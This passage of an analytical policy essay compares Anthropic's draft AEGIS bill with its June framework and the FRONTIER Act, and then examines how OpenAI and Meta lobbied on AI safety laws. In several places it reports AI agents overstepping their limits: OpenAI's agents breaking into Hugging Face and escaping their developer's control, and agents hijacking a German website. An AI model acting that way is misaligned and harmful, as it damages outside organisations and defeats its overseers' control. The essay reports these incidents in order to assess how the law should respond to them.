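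Public employment doesn't guarantee independence either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. He found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they worked in, and some of the staff he interviewed called it regulatory capture. Rotating evaluators between laboratories would reduce this risk, but they would lose some of the familiarity that makes embedded evaluators useful. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder, also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The framework partly addresses this by suggesting that the agency might have to go to court and act only on listed violations.

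These safeguards are voluntary for Anthropic until Congress or a state enacts them. They may not end up in a bill even though they are in the framework, since Anthony Cimino has said that the company's own AEGIS draft left out some of what it wants. Anthropic could adopt two of them now by publishing the terms on which it pays each evaluator and by letting someone else choose the next evaluator.

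## The draft federal bill and the charge that Anthropic weakens the rules

Anthropic's June framework gave legislators several options for stopping dangerous models and supervising evaluators. In the AEGIS draft bill, which Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn of 2026, the company mostly chose the options that would restrain developers least.

### What the draft contains

Politico published the draft on 16 October. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page text, marked privileged and confidential and last edited on 29 September. The draft is unfinished, with an empty findings section, penalties left blank or given as bracketed figures, and three possible titles, including the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety (AEGIS) Act. The text does not name Anthropic, so Rijo treated its origin as unverified.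 But a company spokesperson had already defended the bill as "sensible policies", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

The draft has two tiers, like the state laws. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a $500 million revenue test identifies the largest companies. Developers would have to write safety plans, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

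Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the models every 180 days. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on their findings. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

To stop the model, Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC, that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the judge agreed, he or she could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. CNA reports that the draft bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

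The legal test is harder to meet than this summary suggests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went through the clause in comments that thezvi reproduces. The head of the agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to that explanation. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but Calvin found no instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

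The draft would override state rules on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Calvin reads another clause as stopping states from enforcing any law or court order that would "suspend the development, deployment, or internal use of an AI model".

### How the draft departs from the June framework

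The company's spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework. The bill follows the framework's general design, but not its position on preemption. In June Anthropic wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacted a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, Anthropic wrote, Congress should displace state law only for the specific functions it had chosen to take over, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states.

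The draft meets the second condition fairly well, except for the clause on suspensions. It fails the first because several of its measures are weaker than the framework's strongest. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, made this argument within days, saying that by Anthropic's own standard the draft should not override state law at all.

The largest gap is in the grounds for stopping a model. The framework lists four violations that could justify a remedy:

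- the developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

None of the four requires the danger to be imminent. Under the first three, an agency might stop a company from releasing further models just for obstructing its evaluator. Under the draft, a company that did this might pay a fine, but its models would stay on the market until Commerce could prove that a disaster was close. The framework also covers automated AI research that makes the other dangers worse, but the draft's blocking clause does not.

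Anthropic can point out that the framework suggested requiring the agency to go to court, though only as one of several options. The framework added that an agency might act first in an emergency, with its order lapsing unless a court upheld it. The draft requires the agency to sue but omits the emergency power. The framework also proposed developing standards for evaluators and exploring licences, while the draft calls only for registration. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Shakeel Hashim of Transformer found that evaluators could certify themselves.

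Two changes would make the rules stricter. A court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, and a developer would have to report a model that broke out of its test environment and reached outside systems. In the reply that thezvi reproduces, Anthony Cimino of Anthropic presented both changes as responses to the summer's incidents.

### The FRONTIER Act and the June discussion draft

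Nearly every critic compared the draft to the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz called it a compromise from June, while others dated it to July. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act took its safety rules.

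The discussion draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package. The FRONTIER Act went separately to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped that committee would hold a hearing in November and the full House would vote on a combined bill in December.

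The bill's two authors have narrowed its preemption of state law at each stage. The June draft would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The July bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place general law and rules for businesses that use AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a further revision that would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one. She had not released the revision's full text by the end of the month.

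Anthropic's September draft thus resembles the July bill on preemption, and goes further if Calvin is right about state court orders. The draft is weaker on enforcement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write binding minimum requirements for safety plans. The Under Secretary would also license the evaluators who assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

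The licence gives an evaluator a reason to be strict. The evaluator would lose it if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the fixes it recommended. Evaluators under Anthropic's draft have no licence, so they don't face this penalty. Payment by the developer is a less important difference, because the FRONTIER Act also lets companies pay for their yearly compliance audits.

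| Provision | Advanced AI Framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | AEGIS draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP |
| Stopping a model | Agency order or lawsuit, as legislators choose | Emergency power to halt dangerous models | Court order, only for an imminent catastrophe |
| Evaluators | Standards, and possibly licences | Licensed for the largest developers | Registered, without a licence |
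| Power to write new rules | Possible, with safeguards | Extensive | Almost none |
| Reporting an escape that injures nobody | Only if the model deceived its developer in a dangerous way | Yes | Yes, if the model reached outside systems |
| State law | Overridden only by a federal law as strong as the framework | No new duties in three areas; stronger state laws to survive under the November revision | Overridden in the same three areas, and apparently on suspensions |

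Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, which drew most of the press attention, to define catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act counts more kinds of danger, including chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. Mother Jones objected that under Anthropic's draft the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people. This is overstated, because victims could still sue and general consumer law would still apply, but Mother Jones is right that nobody in the federal government could use the draft to take such a model offline.

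Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the threshold directly from California law. The numbers match, but California uses them to decide which risks a company must plan for and disclose, and it requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material. Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may act and adds that the danger must be imminent. The threshold is reasonable for requiring planning and disclosure, but it is much more demanding as a condition for using an emergency power.

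### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a useful check on the draft because it was alarming without being deadly.

The break-in easily fits the draft's list of dangers, as both a cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, but the harm was too small to meet its threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories had recently disclosed involved more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Mowshowitz concluded that under this threshold the break-in "would not trigger anything".

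He is probably right about blocking, but for a slightly different reason. The test concerns the risk of a catastrophe, so Commerce would not have to wait for one. It could argue that agents capable of entering Hugging Face might enter a hospital network next. But it would have to show that this was about to happen and that no step less drastic than suspending the model, such as disconnecting the agents, would prevent it. Once OpenAI had stopped the agents, a judge could easily reject both claims. Commerce would have a much stronger case if a swarm of agents were still loose inside an electricity company's systems.

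If Cimino has described the draft accurately, Mowshowitz is wrong about reporting, because the draft covers a model that escapes and reaches outside systems, which is what happened at Hugging Face. Here the draft improves on the law it would replace. California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under California's law, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in only if the agents had also deceived the company in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's June framework has nearly the same gap. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that includes a model that breaks out of its test environment.

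The same post criticizes the FRONTIER Act for letting the government see a great deal but act only on large events, so the break-in might not have triggered that bill's emergency power either. But under that bill, the Under Secretary could have responded by requiring every large developer to contain its agents better. Under Anthropic's draft, which allows only very limited rulemaking, Commerce would receive the report but could do little with it until something worse was imminent.

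Eight states are already trying to fill this gap by suing OpenAI. They have asked for an order barring the company from further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If Calvin has read the suspension clause correctly, the draft could prevent the states from enforcing that order even if they won.

### The critics and Cimino's reply

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Calvin was "viscerally angry" and thought that, if passed, it would protect the public from catastrophes less than existing law does. Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against anyone.

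Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was calmer and gave Anthropic some credit for proposing more than other leading laboratories had. He thought its draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in two ways, by having evaluators work with a company continuously and by giving them better access to information. But he considered its rulemaking and shutdown powers much weaker, and he argued that a bill from October should go further than one from July because politicians had become more willing to act in the meantime. He later called the lack of licensing "kind of wild", because evaluators would compete to sell the laboratories the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

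Bullock's objection to the evaluators makes Calvin's objection to the court test more serious. Cimino says an evaluator's assessment would support Commerce's request to a judge. Mowshowitz points out that this evaluator, whom the laboratory picks, would probably be the government's only source inside the company. If the evaluator is lenient, Commerce may never learn of the danger, or may learn of it but have only weak evidence to meet a demanding test.

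Cimino answered four criticisms. On preemption, he said Anthropic wanted any override of state law to be "scalpel-like" and would revise the text. Stanciuc reports that the company called its wording "not precise enough". Cimino promised to make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model". This may not satisfy Calvin, whose complaint was about the courts. A state rule requiring a laboratory to have a working off switch is different from a state court ordering the laboratory to use it.

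Cimino said that the power to block a model was substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used it. He compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace law a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has had notice. The comparison is also unhelpful to Anthropic because the Secretary of Labor can seek such an order when a single worker's life is in danger.

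He conceded more on thresholds, saying it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. On whether the draft had kept up with events, he cited the provisions on internal use and escaped models. He said that Anthropic was working on stricter incident reporting, requirements for evaluators and ways to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. The June framework had already proposed assigning evaluators at random to prevent this, so it is odd that the company was still considering the problem in October.

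Anthropic doesn't appear to have released a revised draft by early December. On 5 November, Baker Botts was still describing the bill as an early, private draft. Amodei's essay of 30 November changed the company's position. It called for a federal minimum that states could exceed in many areas and an agency that could block models before a danger became imminent. But an essay is easier to write than a statute, and the September text is still the only federal bill Anthropic is known to have drafted from its framework.

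### Why Anthropic might have written it this way

One explanation is that Anthropic fears the executive branch. Bullock observed that rulemaking and emergency shutdown, where the draft is weakest, are also the powers a president could most easily abuse against an AI company he or she disliked. Anthropic had recent experience of this, since the government had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. A company in that position could want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department even if it sincerely wanted dangerous models stopped.

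The draft would protect Anthropic less than this explanation implies. Cimino says it leaves export controls and other national security powers in place, and the June order was an export control. Fear of the president also doesn't explain why the draft would weaken state courts. He doesn't control those courts, and a company worried about federal abuse would have some reason to keep the states strong.

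The second explanation is that Anthropic wanted a bill that could pass. Cimino said some members of Congress were reluctant to support a safety law unless it also limited regulation. Republicans controlled Congress when Anthropic wrote the draft, and Obernolte was hoping for a vote in December. This explains why the draft included some preemption, but not how much it included, because the FRONTIER Act already had sponsors from both parties and stronger enforcement. Anthropic could have supported that act and asked for Bullock's two improvements.

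The election then removed much of the reason for the compromise. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Mowshowitz had warned that Anthropic was using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to get preemption that the next Congress would refuse. The timing fits his suspicion, but it fits equally well if Anthropic feared that Congress would pass nothing for another year.

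That leaves corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that bind it. Critics of AI companies often struggle to say what the public interest requires, but here Anthropic had written it down in June. The draft is more lenient to developers than that June document on the grounds for blocking and the quality of evaluators. The suspension clause is the most suspicious part because it appears to protect developers from state courts, has no obvious safety benefit, and is not among the three subjects on which the FRONTIER Act bars new state duties. It could also be a drafting mistake in an unfinished text, which Anthropic could show by deleting it.

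Even on the least charitable reading, the draft would be only an attempt at capture. No committee has adopted it, and the leading House bill has since moved towards the states. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but that doesn't show the lobbying had any influence. The draft probably has a mixture of causes. Fear of the administration explains the high bar for blocking, and the hope of Republican votes explains some preemption. Neither explains the unlicensed evaluators or the apparent limit on state courts very well, and for those provisions commercial self-interest is at least as plausible as carelessness.

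### Too much regulation and too little

David Sacks says Anthropic wants rules so burdensome that only it can comply with them, while Calvin says it wants rules so weak that they would stop almost nothing. They can't both be right about the blocking clause. A power that the government could use only when a catastrophe was imminent would hardly ever delay a competitor's release, so it can't be a barrier to entry. If Commerce could easily use the power to delay a small laboratory's model, it could also delay Anthropic's, and Calvin's complaint would be wrong.

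Bullock expects evaluators without licences to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. If he is right, a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue will have little trouble paying for one. Strict licensing would make audits more useful but also scarcer and more expensive, so the FRONTIER Act requires licensed assessments only for companies with billions in revenue. If Anthropic had wanted to burden its challengers, it would have proposed licensed evaluators for every company above the $500 million threshold.

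The two charges can still be true of different clauses, and the draft's size thresholds give Sacks's complaint some support. The draft's definition of a frontier developer starts at a tenth of California's computing threshold and has no revenue test, whereas the June framework exempted every company below its financial thresholds. Any duties that apply to the lower tier would reach small developers Anthropic had proposed to exempt three months earlier. A critic could fairly say that the draft covers too many companies and gives the government too little power over the largest ones.

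## How OpenAI and Meta have acted on the same rules

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta could all afford the safety plans and audits that Anthropic has supported, and all would gain if the cost deterred new competitors. Their response to the rules is therefore a test of Sacks's charge. If the rules protected large AI developers as a class, these companies should have wanted them too. They mostly opposed the rules in 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI began supporting them in 2026.

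### Altman's licensing proposal

Critics accused OpenAI of regulatory capture more than two years before Sacks accused Anthropic of it. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain capability level and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He added that the rules should be strictest for OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and should leave room for startups and open-source projects. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, warned that regulation might keep out small companies while achieving little else. Investors and open-source developers soon accused Altman of wanting that result.

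Licensing is a much stronger barrier than a duty to publish a safety plan, because a developer without a licence can't operate at all. It resembles the permission that airlines once needed from the Civil Aeronautics Board. Anthropic didn't propose a federal power to block models until June 2026.

But OpenAI's lobbying did not match Altman's testimony. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had privately urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. If he had wanted licensing to protect OpenAI from competitors, he should have wanted it more by then, because the company had far more business to protect.

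The New Republic draws an apt comparison with fossil fuel companies. Before the Paris climate talks, many of them backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce, while still lobbying against particular laws they disliked. OpenAI similarly endorsed a sweeping federal regime that Congress was unlikely to create, then opposed a California bill that could realistically pass.

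### OpenAI against state law

OpenAI (2024) sent its letter opposing SB 1047 to Senator Wiener on 21 August 2024, the same day Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should handle biological and nuclear risks because it has the expertise, and that states would compete with it for scarce specialists. He also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

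Wiener's reply shows how OpenAI's position differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic had sent the legislature a list of changes that would win its support, while OpenAI objected to California regulating frontier models at all. No amendment could meet that objection, and it would apply equally to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

OpenAI opposed state AI rules more explicitly after Trump took office. In March 2025 Chris Lehane, then its vice president of global affairs, sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and asked for relief from them. Under the proposals, companies would share information with the government and let it test their models on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participating companies would get liability protection, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security.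 Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although Newsom had vetoed it six months earlier.

TechTarget reported that Google, like OpenAI, asked for preemption of what it called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) describes a change among the top AI companies, from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China.

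In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, Lehane (2025) made a narrower request to Newsom, asking that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code, and it was already working with the federal agency, so it could have complied through steps it was already taking. Meta had refused to sign the code in July, so it would have needed a federal agreement.

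Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers, arguing that larger companies could better bear the cost. California exempted them from most duties but adopted only a narrow version of his main idea. The state can accept compliance with a suitable federal rule in place of its own incident reporting.

### Lehane's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI changed course in the spring of 2026. It endorsed SB 315, which the Illinois House passed in May with no votes against, as Transformer reported. On 3 June OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as a common model for the states. The agenda also called for a federal law requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models. OpenAI wanted a comprehensive framework, once Congress had passed it, to preempt state laws on the same risks.

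OpenAI went further after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by making developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and by requiring better cybersecurity throughout. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on 9 September to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity, incident reporting and progress towards AI that improves itself. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation.

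In 2025, Lehane argued that Congress should set the rules for frontier AI and the states should stay out. He later called his approach to the states "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws, those laws become a national baseline in practice, and Congress then writes that baseline into federal law.

OpenAI would benefit if Congress copied the state laws and then stopped states from adding to them. The company would then face one national rule about as demanding as SB 315, which it has already accepted. Lehane wrote that harmonising the laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but his September essay doesn't specify whether states could still go further after Congress acts. The June agenda suggests they couldn't, at least on the same risks. OpenAI's position is therefore close to the one that got Anthropic into trouble over the AEGIS draft, and in both cases the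 question is how strong the federal law would be.

Some of the September support came too late to matter. Lehane endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed, including SB 813 on independent assessors and AB 1405 on AI auditors. Newsom signed those two the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills, and said it changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities. The August request is better evidence that OpenAI's position changed, because it concerned duties that no legislature had yet agreed to.

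### Meta and open models

Meta's objections to SB 1047 were more specific than OpenAI's. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* describes a five-page letter that Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener in June 2024. Sherman complained that the bill would hold developers to testing standards that didn't exist, put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", and harm small businesses. Wiener answered that the bill didn't cover startups or ban open models. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Microsoft and Google also sent lawmakers long letters.

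The complaint about open models follows from how Meta makes money, which is almost entirely through advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that selling access to AI models wasn't Meta's business, so giving them away cost it little. Meta also benefits from open release because outside developers improve the tools around its models and it avoids depending on a competitor's closed model. A rule that makes open release harder therefore threatens a strategy that Anthropic and OpenAI don't rely on.

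Lobbyists for Meta and other companies also urged the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the Financial Times reported in June 2025. Meta lobbied against SB 53, according to TechCrunch, but called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta founded with IBM, campaigned against the RAISE Act.

| Measure | OpenAI | Evidence | Meta | Evidence |
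|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Own letter | Opposed | Own letter |
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | No known endorsement, but had asked for preemption in March | Own submission to the White House | Supported | Press report on lobbyists |
| SB 53, 2025 | Lobbied against it; listed it as supported by June 2026 | Press reports; own agenda | Lobbied against it; later called it a positive step | Press reports |
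| RAISE Act, New York | Supported by June 2026 | Own agenda | Opposed through the AI Alliance | Trade group's campaign |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Supported | Own agenda | No known statement | None |
| Federal preemption | Sought in 2025 with voluntary testing; since June 2026, only with a comprehensive federal law | Own submission and agenda | Sought through the moratorium | Press report on lobbyists |

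### Political money

Meta gave $65 million to political groups for the 2026 elections, its largest political spending to date. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes four super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One supported Republicans and another Democrats. The money went first to Texas and Illinois, where it supported candidates in at least four state legislative races. The Decoder attributed the campaign to Meta's worry about rules that differ from state to state.

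Meta then took back $25 million, about 38 per cent of the $65 million it had given. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, says that the American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million of the $45 million it had received, in July and August, and that a California group returned $3 million of its $20 million. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them.

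The blogger thezvi took the refunds as a sign that power was shifting towards people who want regulation. But Meta may have decided that the money would do no good, without changing its mind about regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races, apparently because voters had come to dislike the industry.

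OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz also funds, and then cancelled a second $25 million. Brockman said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Common Dreams' *Meta Drops $65 Million on Super PACs to Back Pro-AI Candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future wants national AI rules that override state rules.

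OpenAI's record is harder to interpret because its president, Brockman, donated to Leading the Future. The company came to support the RAISE Act, while Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored it, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. Brockman made the donation personally, but Lehane has said he advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way". Leading the Future's nonprofit arm backed SB 315, but only after the bill had passed.

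By comparison, Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which favours tighter rules. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

### What their opposition shows

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed SB 1047. They employ people whose job is to know which laws would help them, so their opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bill would have benefited every large developer.

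However, these companies don't provide equally good evidence. Complying with SB 1047 might have required Meta to give up open release, and Meta had few sales to gain from competitors because it didn't sell access to its models. It would have opposed the bill even if the bill had been an excellent barrier to entry for everyone else, so its opposition is weak evidence about Anthropic.

OpenAI is the better comparison because, like Anthropic, it sold closed models in 2024 through subscriptions and paid developer access. It also had several times Anthropic's revenue, so any protection from newcomers should have been worth more to it. If the bill had offered much protection, OpenAI would at least have asked for amendments, as Anthropic did. Instead, it tried to have the issue handled entirely at the federal level.

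A critic can accept all this and still argue that the rules favour Anthropic in particular. The 2009 tobacco law, which Philip Morris supported and its largest rivals opposed, shows why the comparison test can't rule this out. Such a critic would expect OpenAI to oppose the rules if Anthropic were trying to raise its rivals' costs.

Anthropic's most plausible advantage of this kind is its reputation. Much of its business comes from companies. A bank or hospital can't easily judge how safe a model is, so it may pay more to a supplier known for caution. OpenAI has a much larger consumer business (Lehane claimed more than 400 million ChatGPT users in March 2025), and people who use a chatbot for everyday tasks probably don't read risk reports. Mandatory reports would make it easier for business customers to compare companies, which would help whichever company looked best.

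But that advantage might not last. If every large laboratory has to publish the same reports and pass the same audit, an OpenAI salesman can hand a bank the same documents as his competitor from Anthropic, and having been careful voluntarily would be worth less. The reputation Anthropic gets from advocating regulation may even be worth more before the rules pass. So reputation gives Anthropic more reason to campaign for the rules than to want them passed.

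Critics could settle part of this dispute by showing that Anthropic wins more contracts in regulated industries after a disclosure law takes effect, or that buyers reject competitors because of their published reports. No critic has produced such evidence, and the laws are probably too new to have produced any.

OpenAI's change of position also weakens the test for 2026. The two leading sellers of closed models now support the same three state laws, as we would expect if the laws benefited both companies. Critics close to the White House make that argument, according to NDTV. But the laws OpenAI came to support are much lighter than SB 1047, so it may support them only because it thinks they would place little burden on it.

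### Alarm, entrenchment or fear of something worse

OpenAI says its policy had to change because AI became more dangerous. The incidents of 2026 make this believable. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Reuters reported that others had hijacked a German website and used it as a message board. The Hugging Face attack can explain its requests of August and September, but not the original change in policy, because OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 in the spring and published its agenda on 3 June.

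Advances in the models could explain the shift even without an incident, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview had alarmed officials in April. Politics could also explain it. In May Lehane told Axios that he feared AI was becoming unpopular. Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) summarised his view that AI companies "need light regs, contracts" and could be "crushed by bad politics". A company with that worry might support a moderate law to head off a harsher one, even if it didn't fear its own models or want to exclude startups.

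The case for entrenchment rests mainly on cost. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI's statement that better security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control systems company AI Squared, told him that the same requirements could become a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to smaller ones. Kimura said the protections might also be needed, even if they had that effect.

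Monitoring would favour large AI companies more if its cost were mostly fixed than if it rose in proportion to computing. If checking a model's behaviour adds 5 per cent to a laboratory's computing bill, a company that spends $10 billion on computing pays $500 million and one that spends $1 billion pays $50 million, so neither gains an advantage. But if each also needs $100 million of engineering work to build the system, that adds 1 per cent to the larger company's computing bill and 10 per cent to the smaller one's. OpenAI has said its safeguards require both engineering and "meaningful compute", but hasn't published the proportions. It would be easier to judge whether monitoring entrenches large companies if OpenAI published them or offered its monitoring software to competitors at no charge.

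It is easier to check which companies the rules would cover. Lehane wants federal duties to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and not to startups or researchers far from the frontier. That counts against entrenchment as long as OpenAI keeps to this position. But he also wants obligations to depend on capabilities, and a small laboratory might one day build a very capable model. If OpenAI then asked Congress to drop the requirement that a company be well resourced, it would be asking for its new competitors to be regulated. There is a safety argument for that, but the request would fit entrenchment much better than the present one does.

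A company that was alarmed should also accept duties that could embarrass it or cost it money. One of OpenAI's requests passes this test fairly well. It wants developers to give prompt written notice when their models break another organisation's security controls and gain material access to its protected systems. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials knew about the hijacked German website for weeks without disclosing it. A notice rule could have forced them to tell the owner, so OpenAI's own recent conduct might have violated the duty it was requesting.

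In September 2026, OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors had just read about its agents escaping. Supporting regulation was an easy way to reassure them, so the company's behaviour after the share sale will be more informative, especially if a bill with real powers to stop a model comes to a vote. The eight states suing OpenAI may produce better evidence sooner, because a lawsuit can force it to hand over internal messages about why it changed its policy.

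### Applying the capture test to OpenAI and Meta

Companies that lobby against rules can also be guilty of corrosive capture. Critics who test Anthropic for influence, intent and a departure from the public interest should apply the same tests to its competitors.

OpenAI's March 2025 submission is the strongest evidence of lobbying against the public interest. It asked the federal government to override state rules on frontier model security and replace them with a voluntary programme. Eighteen months later, Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". By that standard, the earlier proposal was inadequate. OpenAI can reply that models were less capable in March 2025 and that a company may learn from experience. But the proposal would have removed the states' power to respond as models improved, which is a drawback even if voluntary testing was enough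 at the time.

Like OpenAI's 2025 proposal, Anthropic's AEGIS draft would override some state law, but it would put compulsory duties in its place instead of a voluntary programme. OpenAI's proposal therefore gives more reason to suspect an attempt to weaken the rules.

OpenAI asked in writing for liability protection and would have been among the beneficiaries. It argued that state laws would burden American companies while Chinese companies ignored them. Meta had a commercial reason to oppose SB 1047, and it also made a public argument about open models that many independent researchers shared. As with Anthropic, each company's public argument supported the same policy as its commercial interest, so it is unclear which mattered more.

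The companies' influence on the outcomes is harder to establish. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft lobbied against it, but members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, which wasn't OpenAI's argument. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. California passed SB 53 over the companies' objections, and nobody in the Illinois House voted against SB 315 despite Meta's spending in the state.

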